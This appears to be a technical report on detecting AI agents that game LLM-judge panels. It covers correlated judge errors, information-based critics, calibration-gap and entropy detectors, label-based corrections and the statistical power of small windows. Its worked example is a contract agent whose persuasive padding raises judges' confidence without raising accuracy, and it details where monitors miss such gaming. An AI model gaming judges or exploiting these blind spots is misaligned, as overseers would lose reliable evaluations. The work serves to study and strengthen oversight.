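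More capable models also seem to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on errors more often, even after controlling for whether they had the same developer.

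They also simulated one model marking another's answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it rejected correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. If the contract agent runs on a model related to its judges, they are therefore more likely to miss its ordinary mistakes, even before any optimisation starts.

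Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. They measured similarity as agreement beyond chance,

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp),

where c_obs is how often two models agree and c_exp is how often independent models with the same accuracy would. Across nine judges and 39 models, judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The relationship held after controlling for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked its smaller sibling Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

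Goel and colleagues do not claim to have shown that similarity causes the higher scores, because they could not make a model less similar without also making it worse. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but the panel with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggests that newer models still have the problem.

The most extreme figure comes from agents rather than judges. In their August 2026 experiment, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that when at least one of two copies of the same model failed a mission, both failed 90.0% of the time. For two independent agents that each failed 20% of missions, the figure would be 11%. The researchers warn, however, that measures of this kind depend on how often each agent fails. If one agent fails 10% of missions and another fails 20%, the figure can't exceed 50%, however closely their failures are linked.

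Combining strong and weak judges reduces the overlap in their errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the errors of leading models and small open-weight models correlated at only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so much of their disagreement with the stronger judges would come from their own errors. A weak judge might be more useful as a non-voting monitor. It would often disagree with the panel from the start, so an increase in disagreement would be the reason to investigate.

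A panel can also look more independent while its verdicts get worse. In another test from the same study, the researchers altered the reference labels for up to 20% of 2,000 response pairs so that a biased group within a panel of ten made the majority verdict wrong. The measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0. Groups of judges also cause errors outside this artificial test. In unaltered data, removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majority verdicts on one dataset and 97 of 523 on another.

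### Measuring shared information instead of quality

Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a language model as a *critic* that decides whether two answers respond to the same source, such as the same document or contract clause, rather than which answer is better, as an ordinary judge would. If an agent has read a clause carefully, its answer should have more in common with another agent's answer about that clause than with an answer about a different one.

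The score is the critic's true positive rate minus its false positive rate. Suppose two agents review the same clauses. If the critic correctly accepts 85% of the pairs of answers about the same clause and wrongly accepts 15% of the mismatched pairs, the score is 0.70. If one agent starts writing "this clause may constitute a material breach" about everything, the critic can no longer match its answers to clauses. It might then accept 50% of the matched pairs and 45% of the mismatched ones, for a score of 0.05.

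With the best possible critic, this score equals the *total variation distance* between the distributions of matched and mismatched pairs, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two distributions. This distance ranges from 0 to 1 and, used this way, is a form of *mutual information*, a measure of how much one answer reveals about another.

The argument that agents cannot game such a score rests on a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*. Let Y₁ and Y₂ be what two agents have learned from a clause, and let θ(Y₁) be the first agent's answer after any rewording, padding or distortion. Since the agent produces the answer from Y₁ alone, the answer cannot contain more information about Y₂ than Y₁ did:

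I(θ(Y₁); Y₂) ≤ I(Y₁; Y₂).

Manipulating an answer cannot raise the true mutual information, so an agent maximizes its score by reporting what it has learned.

This guarantee concerns information, not quality. An agent that swapped "complies" and "breaches" in every answer would preserve all the information, because a reader who knew about the swap could undo it. Padding every answer with the same legal vocabulary also leaves the measure's true value unchanged, as long as the original content remains. The measure would therefore not fall in response to the vocabulary trick in Wahi's production loop, but it might expose the trick indirectly if the judges' score rose and the shared information did not.

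Shared errors are a problem for this measure too. If both agents misread a limitation of liability in the same way, their answers match and the measure counts the mistake as shared information. Because the agents are also language models, the correlations described above make this likely.

### Why a bounded measure needs fewer samples

The usual measure of mutual information, due to Shannon, has no upper limit. Robertson and Koyejo show that this makes high values very hard to establish from a sample. Suppose an estimator examines *N* pairs of answers and gives a lower bound on the information they share, without making assumptions about how the answers are distributed. With probability at least 1 − δ − 1/*k*, where δ is the estimator's allowed error rate and *k* is any whole number, the bound cannot exceed

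- ln(2*k*N²) for Shannon information,
- 1 − 1/(2*k*N²) for total variation.

The proof replaces the real distribution of answers with a simpler one that has only 2*k*N² possibilities. A sample of *N* pairs usually looks the same whichever distribution it comes from, because repeats are rare in both. An estimator that avoids overestimating information therefore can't return more than the simpler distribution contains.

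With 50 pairs and *k* = 10, the limit for Shannon information is 10.8 nats. Each additional nat multiplies the minimum number of pairs by 1.65, so certifying 20 nats would take at least about 4,900 pairs, and 30 nats at least about 730,000. For total variation, the limit with 50 pairs is 0.99998 out of a maximum of 1, so the limit hardly matters.

The theorem removes an obstacle for bounded measures, but it doesn't mean that 50 pairs are enough for a precise result. In the earlier example, 50 matched and 50 mismatched pairs would give a score of 0.70 with a margin of error of about ±0.14. A margin that wide could easily hide a small decline in an agent's work.

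### Results under attack

Robertson and Koyejo tested the method on ten datasets of translation, summarisation and peer review. For each, they prompted about 30 versions of an agent, some to do the task faithfully and others to distort their answers or make little effort. GPT-4o-mini served as both the critic and the ordinary judge, so the study compares two questions put to the same model.

The *area under the curve* here is the probability that a pair of faithful agents scores higher on an item than a pair that includes a problematic one, so 0.5 is chance. On the nine translation and summarisation datasets, the critic scored 0.70 to 0.77 and the judge 0.54 to 0.68. On peer reviews, the critic (0.54) and the judge (0.49) were both close to chance.

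The researchers tested four attacks, each a mechanical change to the text, on one dataset of Reddit summaries. The table also includes a Shannon-type measure estimated from the probabilities a model assigned to the text.

| Attack | Total variation critic | Shannon-type measure | Ordinary judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Flipping upper and lower case | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
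| Imposing a standard format | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Adding constant padding | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Inserting repeated patterns | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The critic held up better than the Shannon-type measure, as the theory predicts. The judge's poor results are weaker evidence about the effect of attacks, because it was already close to chance before them. It did much better when the researchers averaged over many items. With access to the source, it separated good from problematic agents on nine of the ten datasets, and it beat the critic on two. GPT-4o-mini is long out of date, so current judges would probably do better on single items.

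The attacks gamed the critic, raising its scores by 0.03 to 0.11 while making it worse at telling good agents from bad ones. The data-processing inequality applies to the true mutual information, but the score is a language model's estimate, which has its own weaknesses. The four attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas an optimisation loop would search for whatever the critic overrates and might find something more effective than changing the case of letters.

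Comparing answers in pairs also requires many judgements. According to *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025), the number of comparisons in the original method grows with the square of the number of agents. An optimiser that tries 20 prompts on 50 clauses produces 1,000 answers, which a panel of three can score with 3,000 judgements. Comparing every pair of prompts on every clause takes 9,500 judgements, not counting the mismatched pairs that the method also needs.

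## What the gap between confidence and accuracy can and cannot show

The calibration gap depends on accuracy as well as confidence, so unlike verdict entropy, it can distinguish a perfect agent from one that fools every judge. Gaming that raises confidence without changing accuracy widens the gap. When the agent really improves, confidence and accuracy rise together, so the gap need not change.

The persuasive style raises the contract agent's gap from 0.10 to 0.16, which would trigger Bhardwaj's detector because it is just above the limit of 0.15. If accuracy had risen by 0.06 along with confidence, the gap would have stayed at 0.10.

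This works only because the agent is fairly inaccurate. Confidence can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed 1 minus the accuracy. If an agent gets more than 85% of clauses right, gaming that leaves its accuracy unchanged can't push the gap past the detector's limit of 0.15. The detector also responds differently depending on how confident the judges were at the start. If they begin 0.05 underconfident, their confidence must rise by more than 0.20 to trigger a warning, but if they begin 0.14 overconfident, a rise of just over 0.01 is enough. A smaller limit, applied to the change in the gap since a baseline period, would reduce both problems.

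The signal also assumes that gaming makes judges more confident, and Bhardwaj gives no evidence that it does. Judges might report a confidence of 0.90 for every answer, padded or not, while changing more of their verdicts from revise to approve. The approval rate would rise and the gap would stay at 0.10. Some judges' scores are this rigid. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026), the open-weight model Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific rationale for each. If a judge's confidence were that rigid, the gap would change almost only when accuracy changed.

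### The agent's confidence or the judges'

Bhardwaj's rule uses "self-reported confidence" without specifying whether the agent or the judges report it. The choice matters, as three hypothetical versions of the contract agent show:

| Version of the agent | Accuracy | Agent's confidence | Judges' confidence | Agent's gap | Judges' gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
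| Padded reasons that impress the judges | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Bolder claims that the judges ignore | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The detector flags padding only if it uses the judges' confidence, and flags the bolder agent only if it uses the agent's own confidence. Flagging the bolder agent is a false alarm, because that agent hasn't fooled anyone.

A fixed limit on the agent's gap would also produce many false alarms, because agents overestimate themselves even without gaming. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on 22% of tasks, a gap of 55 percentage points. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best calibration, so rewording the question could by itself change the gap. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in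 LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three methods it tested, and suggests that agents tend to justify actions they have committed to. It concludes that such confidence is useful for ranking answers but needs recalibration before it can be treated as a probability.

Recalibration is harder for agents than for models that answer a single question. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) argue that existing methods do not handle errors that compound over many steps or uncertainty from external tools. They instead train a simple calibrator on features of the agent's whole run.

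The judges' confidence is closer to what a gaming detector needs, and it can be informative on material that nobody has gamed. In *PRECISE* (2026), Claude 3 Sonnet judged whether search results were relevant. It gave nearly all the relevant results a confidence of at least 0.5, and most of the irrelevant ones 0.4 or less. But that model is old, and nobody was optimising the search results to get high scores from it.

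### When the judges supply the accuracy

The gap also depends on "observed accuracy", but Bhardwaj doesn't specify who observes it. If the platform counts an answer as correct whenever the panel approves it, the gap compares the judges' confidence with their own approval rate. Suppose the panel approves 80% of answers at first and 95% after the change in style, while true accuracy stays at 80%. The measured gap shrinks from 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10 to 0.96 − 0.95 = 0.01, so gaming makes the judges look better calibrated.

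This is a realistic worry. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) reports that most existing pipelines either treat judges' outputs as ground truth or apply rough corrections that don't model the judges' errors.

The circularity can also be partial, which makes it harder to notice. Wahi had quality labels for 54 directories of code, but human experts had scored only 15 of them. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. Suppose the contract agent's labels came from the same mix, and the labelling model fell for the persuasive style as readily as the panel did. The observed accuracy would be

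(15 × 0.80 + 39 × 0.95) / 54 = 0.91,

and the gap would be 0.05 instead of 0.16. An operator who believed the labels were trustworthy would see no warning.

### What the averages hide

Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel out in the simple gap. Suppose the judges assign a confidence of 0.95 to 50 answers, 35 of which are correct, and 0.65 to another 50, 45 of which are correct. Average confidence and accuracy are both 0.80, so the gap is zero, even though confidence is off by 0.25 in each group and is higher for the less accurate group.

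*Expected calibration error* catches this. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the size of the gap in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |conf_b − acc_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total, and conf_b and acc_b are the bin's average confidence and accuracy. In this example it is 0.25.

Calibration error measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but ignores its direction, so it cannot distinguish judges that have become too cautious from judges that an agent has fooled. A judge that gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 has no calibration error if 80% are correct, even though its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Small samples also inflate the measure. If perfectly calibrated judges spread 50 answers evenly over five bins at confidences of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, the average error from chance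 alone is about 0.08. For detecting gaming, the signed gap among the most confident approvals is probably more useful than an average over all answers, because successful gaming puts wrong answers among those approvals.

Neither measure can reveal a decline in work that nobody labels. Suppose half the agent's clauses come from leases and half from supply agreements, and the lawyers check only the supply agreements. The judges' confidence is 0.90 and accuracy is 0.80 on both types. If accuracy on leases then falls to 0.60 and nothing else changes, the gap across all clauses doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, but the measured gap stays at 0.10.

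Pooling different kinds of work can hide a decline even when checks cover it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a drop in quality in one topic, on a criterion where a cheap judge could not detect it. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when a stronger judge checked 30% of items. A monitor that tracked each topic separately could detect it with the same checking budget.

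### Correcting judges with a few labels

Since trusted labels are expensive, several methods combine a few of them with many cheap verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) starts from two error rates measured on a labelled set. *Sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of correct answers that the panel approves, and *specificity*, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If the panel approves a share p of all answers, the estimated accuracy is

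θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose the panel approves 95% of correct contract answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones. If the approval rate p is 0.80, the formula gives an accuracy of (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80, which is correct. Now suppose the answers use the persuasive style, and out of every 100 the panel approves all 80 correct ones and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. This raises p to 0.95, and with the old error rates the formula gives (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75 = 1.00, although the true accuracy is still 0.80.

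The formula fails here because it needs q₀ and q₁ to stay stable between calibration and use, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states, and gaming changes those rates. Collecting more labels from before the gaming does not fix this. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) found that 48 labelled rows per condition were too few for a precise corrected result. It adds that a larger sample would narrow the interval but would still rely on the assumption that the labelled rows resemble the target.

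*Prediction-powered inference* avoids the problem if the labels come from a random sample of the agent's current answers. It takes the judges' average over the unlabelled answers and adds the average difference between the true and judged scores in the labelled sample. If the panel approves 95% of 1,000 new answers, and approves 48 of another 50 of which a lawyer finds only 40 correct, the estimate is

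0.95 + (0.80 − 0.96) = 0.79.

Each new version of the agent generally needs fresh labels. An optimisation loop that rewrites the prompt every day may need more labels than the lawyers can supply.

### The limit on label savings

A judge model's verdicts can replace only some of the labels an evaluation needs. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no debiasing method can cut the required labels by more than half.

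The theorem covers scores that are either right or wrong, labels drawn at random, and methods whose estimates are correct on average. It treats the scores as black boxes and does not model which prompts are hard. It also requires the judge's accuracy, meaning the share of outputs on which its verdict matches the trusted label, to be at least 0.5 and no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy.

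The argument has two steps. An estimate from *n* labels alone has a variance of b(1 − b)/*n*, where b is the model's true accuracy. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores. Even an unlimited supply of verdicts can remove at most a share ρ² of that variance, so the verdicts make each label worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. Dorner and colleagues use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no method in this class does better.

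The second step shows that ρ² cannot exceed one half. The contract agent gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, and a judge that agrees with the lawyers 80% of the time makes 20 mistakes, as many as there are errors to find. Its verdicts are most informative if it catches all 20 wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20 correct ones. Half of its rejections are then false, ρ² is 0.375, and each label is worth 1.6 labels used without the judge. Matching the precision of 100 such labels would still take 63. As the agent and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the best-case ρ² approaches 0.5 and the value of each label approaches two.

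A better judge can reduce the number of labels needed by a larger factor. If it makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the agent, the limit on that factor becomes 2/ε. The original contract panel agrees with the lawyers on 92% of answers, and the agent's accuracy is 80%, so ε is 0.4 and the limit is five. The panel's actual factor is 2.3, so 50 labels could replace 114. After the change in style, the factor falls to 1.27, and 50 labels replace only 63. Anyone who chooses the number of labels based on the panel's performance before gaming will therefore have too few when they need to detect it.

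Agreement rates would give little warning of this. The gamed panel still agrees with the lawyers on 85% of answers, but it overrates the agent by 0.15. Dorner and colleagues prove that an agreement rate of *r* is compatible with a bias of up to 1 − *r*, and the gamed panel's bias equals that maximum.

In their experiments, the savings were mostly smaller than the limit allows. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, the savings factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot replies, it stayed below two for all six models. Using a judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models are old, but the theorem doesn't depend on which models are used. The theorem allows larger savings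 on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

### Choosing which answers to label

Random sampling may waste some of the lawyers' time on answers that add little information. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), a cheap judge scores every output, and a policy chooses which ones also get an expensive rating until the budget runs out. *Metric Match* (2026) selects texts so that the estimated relationship between judge and human scores is close to the true one. In *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven selection methods and reported up to 41% better precision than random sampling in measuring how well a judge matches humans.

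The method of choosing which answers a person checks has to allow an unbiased estimate of accuracy. If a lawyer reads half of the answers on which the judges disagree and 5% of those they approve unanimously, each label in the first group should count twice and each in the second 20 times. Without these weights, disputed answers would be overrepresented and the agent would look less accurate than it is.

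Labeling the answers that judges are least sure about can miss successful gaming, because it produces answers that they approve confidently. In the example above, only the 5% sample could reveal a bias that all the judges share. Li observed a related failure when a cheap judge decided which items a stronger one should check. One published selection rule stayed at zero when the cheap judge overrated the work. Another detected the decline, but only at nearly 90% of the cost of checking everything.

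Li's own method checks more items as evidence of a decline builds up, and it needed far fewer checks overall. For the faintest declines, it did no better than a fixed budget of random checks, which is consistent with a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that Li cites. A gaming detector should therefore reserve a large share of its labels for a random sample that includes answers every judge approved.

### Gaming, a changed judge or different work

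Even a correctly measured gap can widen for reasons other than gaming. The provider may have replaced the judge model, or the agent may have started to receive harder contracts. Three tests can help to tell these causes apart:

| Cause | Current judge re-scores old labelled answers | Gap within each type of contract | Old and new prompts on the same clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | No change | Widens | New prompt has a wider gap |
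| Changed judge | Scores shift | Usually shifts | Similar gap for both |
| Changed task mix | No change | No change | Similar gap for both |

The first test needs a fixed set of answers with trusted labels. Because the answers and labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can systematically change the gap between its confidence and its accuracy. Rewriting the rubric counts as changing the judge.

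Li tested this with real model updates. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge, average scores on most criteria rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on a dataset of assistant responses. A frozen set of 50 items, with one re-scored for every 20 new items, detected the change in only 7% of runs. A frozen set of 200, with one re-scored for every five new items, detected it in all 60 runs, but in only 83% of runs on a second dataset, which consisted of summaries.

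A frozen set that is too small can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. In Li's simulation of a much harsher judge, using the smaller set led to the product being wrongly blamed in 48 of 60 runs, because the falling scores triggered the main monitor before the frozen set showed that the judge was the cause. The larger set never led to this error on the same data. However, Li's main monitor detects only falling scores, so it would miss gaming that raises them.

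A smaller check may be enough before replacing a judge. Zhang and Yang recommend about 200 calls on frozen items, with a minimum of around 24 items for a judge that still separates good work from bad. They write that recalibration can address a shift in the overall level of scores, but that a change in how the judge ranks items requires fresh scoring. They advise against deploying a judge that stops separating good work from bad, as Mistral-Small 3.2 did.

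Their results also show why the frozen items should resemble current work. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on the frozen items but only 0.11 stricter on a wider pool, where the difference could have been due to chance. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, the frozen items understated the shift, which was 0.45 on those items and 0.73 on the wider pool. A stricter judge can also hide gaming. If a new version lowers confidence by 0.06, it cancels the effect of the persuasive style, and the contract agent's gap returns to 0.10.

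Computing the gap separately for each type of contract tests whether the task mix has changed the overall gap. Suppose the judges' confidence is always 0.90, while the agent gets 90% of supply-agreement clauses and 70% of lease clauses right. With equal numbers of each, the overall gap is 0.10. If leases grow to 90% of the work, the overall gap rises to 0.18 and triggers a warning, although the gaps within the two types are still 0 and 0.20. Weighting those gaps by the original mix gives 0.10 again. This works only if the labels cover both types and the contracts within each have not become harder.

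An operator can test for gaming directly by running the original and current prompts on the same fresh clauses and having the same judges score both. A lawyer then reads each clause once and marks both answers without knowing which prompt produced which. If the original prompt gets a confidence of 0.90 and the current one gets 0.96, but both are right on 40 of 50 clauses, the extra 0.06 can't come from a change in the judges or the task mix. If confidence is the same but the current prompt is less accurate, the agent has got worse without raising its score. With only 50 clauses, either difference could still be due to chance.

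Bhardwaj's detector complicates these comparisons because it responds to a medium risk level by rotating the judge model. The next window of 50 may then contain confidence readings from two judges, and the gap can shrink because the new judge is generally less confident. An operator would need both judges to score the same labelled answers before treating a smaller gap as a sign that the gaming has stopped.

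## How many evaluations a fixed window needs

With only 50 evaluations, chance can move the measured calibration gap by several percentage points. Suppose a lawyer has labelled all 50 answers, each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, and the judges' average confidence is a fixed number. The uncertainty in the gap then comes entirely from the share of correct answers. Its typical size is the *standard error*,

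SE = √(a(1 − a)/n),

where a is the agent's true accuracy and n is the number of labelled answers. For the contract agent, with an accuracy of 0.8, it is √(0.16/50) = 0.057.

Treating confidence as fixed makes little difference to the standard error. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.1 across answers, the standard error is 0.058 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 0.055 when it is perfectly calibrated.

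### False alarms in small windows

Suppose the judges' confidence is 0.80, so the true gap is zero. Bhardwaj's detector warns when confidence and accuracy differ by more than 0.15, which is 2.65 standard errors in a window of 50. A normally distributed error is that large, in one direction or the other, about 0.8% of the time. If the detector counts only overconfidence, the rate is about half that. Smaller windows do much worse:

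| Labelled answers | Standard error | False alarms per window, normal approximation | False alarms per window, exact count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.057 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 0.089 | 9% | 4% |
| 10 | 0.126 | 24% | 23% |

The exact figures come from the binomial distribution. With 20 answers, accuracy moves in steps of 0.05, so some results fall exactly on the threshold. The 4% rate assumes that a gap of exactly 0.15 does not trigger a warning. If it does, the rate is 16%.

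A detector that starts working before its window is full would give many false alarms. After ten answers, it would warn about nearly one in four perfectly calibrated systems. Bhardwaj is right that the detector needs a minimum number of answers, and 50 keeps false alarms rare if the judges start out well calibrated.

The contract agent's judges have a confidence of 0.90, so the gap is already 0.10 before any gaming. In about 19% of windows, the measured gap rises above 0.15 by chance and triggers a false alarm.

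### How much gaming a window of 50 misses

The detector catches a true gap of 0.15 about half the time, because it does so only when chance pushes the measured gap above the threshold. A true gap of 0.20 is 0.88 standard errors above the threshold, and the detector catches it in 81% of windows. This is the highest detection rate possible for this agent unless its accuracy falls, because confidence cannot exceed 1 and so the gap cannot exceed 0.20.

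The persuasive style raises the gap to 0.16 and the chance of a warning from 19% to 57%. A warning is weak evidence that scores are being gamed, and the lack of one is even weaker evidence that they aren't.

These figures assume that all 50 answers came after the gaming began. If gaming raises the gap from 0 to 0.20 but affects only half the answers in the window, the average gap is 0.10 and the power is again 19%.

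### Choosing the window from the gap

The usual way to plan a window is to choose the smallest gap worth catching and then calculate how many answers it takes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* calls this gap the minimum detectable effect: *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends the calculation before anyone commissions an evaluation. The number of labelled answers is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × a(1 − a)/δ²,

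where δ is the gap to detect. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, counting both directions, z_α is 1.96. For a power of 80%, z_β is 0.84. The threshold must lie 1.96 standard errors above zero to limit false alarms, and the true gap must lie another 0.84 above the threshold so that 80% of windows exceed it. The gap therefore has to be 2.8 standard errors.

*Memory Canonicalization* (2026), a study of drift in language models' stored memories, applies the same rule to its own results. With a sample of 172, it could reliably detect effects of about 0.033 or larger, but the effect it observed was 0.009. Its null result therefore doesn't rule out a real effect too small for the sample to detect reliably.

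For the contract agent, the formula gives the following. The second column shows how Bhardwaj's fixed threshold performs at 50 answers, for comparison.

| True gap | Power with 50 answers and a threshold of 0.15 | Answers needed for 5% false alarms and 80% power | Threshold to use with that many answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 81% | 32 | 0.139 |
| 0.15 | 50% | 56 | 0.105 |
| 0.10 | 19% | 126 | 0.070 |
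| 0.05 | 4% | about 500 | 0.035 |

Halving the gap quadruples the number of answers needed. The number also depends on the agent's accuracy. If the agent were right only half the time, detecting a gap of 0.10 would take 196 answers instead of 126.

An operator who lengthens the window also has to lower the threshold. If the window grows to 500 answers but the threshold stays at 0.15, the power to detect a gap of 0.10 falls from 19% to 0.3%, because the longer window accurately measures the gap, which is below 0.15. Bhardwaj's default threshold doesn't adjust to the length of the window.

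Fifty answers are therefore enough to detect only large gaps. With a threshold of 0.111 instead of 0.15, a window of 50 would detect a gap of 0.158 with 80% power, but with a 5% false alarm rate. No sample size makes the calibration signal reliable in general, and a stated minimum means little unless it comes with the size of gap it is meant to detect.

Subtle gaming takes far more data to detect. The persuasive style adds only 0.06 to the existing gap. Detecting that change takes about 350 labelled answers if the operator already knows the existing gap precisely. If the operator estimates it from an earlier window of the same length, both windows contribute noise, and each needs about 700. Lowering the threshold alone can't remove the need for more data, because the existing gap would then cause false alarms.

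When a detector raises no alarm, that is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The same problem appears in *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how sensitive judges are to the wording of their prompts. On the relevance task, 13 of 24 results came from tests that could not reliably detect an effect as small as the one reported, as did 13 of 20 on the preference task. An earlier version with three judges reported no effect on factuality, but the larger set of 24 judges did not support that reading.

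### Evaluations without labels

The n in the formula counts only evaluations with trusted labels. If lawyers label one answer in five, a window of 50 evaluations contains ten labels, and the false-alarm rate is 23%, as in the first table.

Prediction-powered inference can give more precise estimates from the same human labels, but it helps less once the agent has adopted the persuasive style. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that judges are worth including when the squared correlation between their scores and human scores is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. The contract panel's squared correlation starts at 0.56 and drops to 0.21 under gaming, barely above the lower limit.

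Arawjo's software does not report any statistics when there are fewer than 15 items or fewer than 15 human labels. He describes this as a practical cutoff that his simulations only loosely support. If humans labeled one evaluation in five, a window would need 75 evaluations to reach 15 labels.

### Entropy from a small window

The entropy signal doesn't need labels, so all 50 evaluations count. If the detector pools the verdicts of a panel that either approves or rejects, the exact chances of an entropy below 0.3 are:

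| Panel verdicts in the window | Panel approves 80% of answers | Panel approves 95% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 90% |
| 20 | 7% | 74% |
| 10 | 11% | 60% |

Fifty evaluations are enough for the entropy signal to detect a rise in approval from 80% to 95%. The calibration signal does much worse, but entropy cannot distinguish gaming from a real improvement, however long the window. The entropy signal is also unreliable near its threshold. If the panel's long-run approval rate is 90%, the true entropy is 0.325 and no warning is due, but 43% of 50-evaluation windows would produce one.

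Small samples also make entropy look lower than it is. In any finite sample, chance makes some verdicts more common and others rarer than they should be, so the observed shares tend to be more uneven than the true ones. The average shortfall equals the expected divergence D between the observed shares and the true ones, which is never negative. For K possible verdicts and a large enough sample of n, it is about

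(K − 1)/(2n).

Miller and Madow derived this formula in the 1950s, and *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) gives a short proof. In *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, Paninski (2003) proved that, for any sample size, the average shortfall is at most ln(1 + (K − 1)/n).

With three possible verdicts, the expected shortfall is 0.02 nats at n = 50 and 0.10 nats at n = 10. An operator who compares the last ten verdicts with a reference set of 500 would see entropy fall by about 0.10 nats on average even if nothing had changed, and could easily mistake this for the start of gaming. Comparing windows of equal length avoids most of the problem.

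The standard remedy, the Miller-Madow correction, adds (K − 1)/(2n) to the measured entropy, where K is usually the number of different verdicts in the sample. It works well for 50 verdicts of three kinds but badly for the votes on a single answer. Suppose three judges vote independently, each with an 80% chance of approving, a 10% chance of asking for revision and a 10% chance of rejecting. The true entropy of each vote is 0.64 nats, but the average measured entropy is 0.33. The correction raises that average only to 0.42, because K is 1 when the judges are unanimous, which makes the correction zero.

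Having many categories causes the same problem. Three judges who each choose among three verdicts can produce 27 patterns, so an entropy computed over patterns would be too low by up to about 0.26 nats in a window of 50. An entropy over the platform's 12 topologies, a possible measure of diversity collapse, would be too low by up to 0.11 nats.

Corrections can't fix an analysis with too few samples per category. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) tested several of them on mutual information, where small samples pushed the estimate up instead of down. In the sparsest cases, the Miller-Madow correction made some estimates negative, which is impossible for mutual information. The other corrections also failed, but less obviously, because they didn't produce impossible values.

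### Calibration error rises by chance

The simple calibration gap has no such bias, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out over many windows. Expected calibration error is biased because it counts chance errors in both directions as miscalibration. *V-ECE* (2026) explains that expected calibration error uses the same answers twice, first to estimate each bin's accuracy and then to measure how far confidence is from that estimate.

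Suppose the contract judges are perfectly calibrated, with confidences all close to 0.80, and the detector sorts 50 answers into ten bins of five. The accuracy in each bin has a standard error of √(0.16/5) = 0.18. The average absolute value of a normal error is 0.8 times its standard deviation, so the expected calibration error is about 0.14, or 0.13 using the exact binomial distribution. Chance alone therefore brings the measure close to the 0.15 threshold, and roughly 30% of windows would exceed it. With the same answers, the simple gap exceeds the threshold in fewer than 1% of windows.

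Bhardwaj's description fits the simple gap better, but a developer could easily choose the binned version because it is more common in research. With 50 answers, the binned version would make the default threshold nearly useless.

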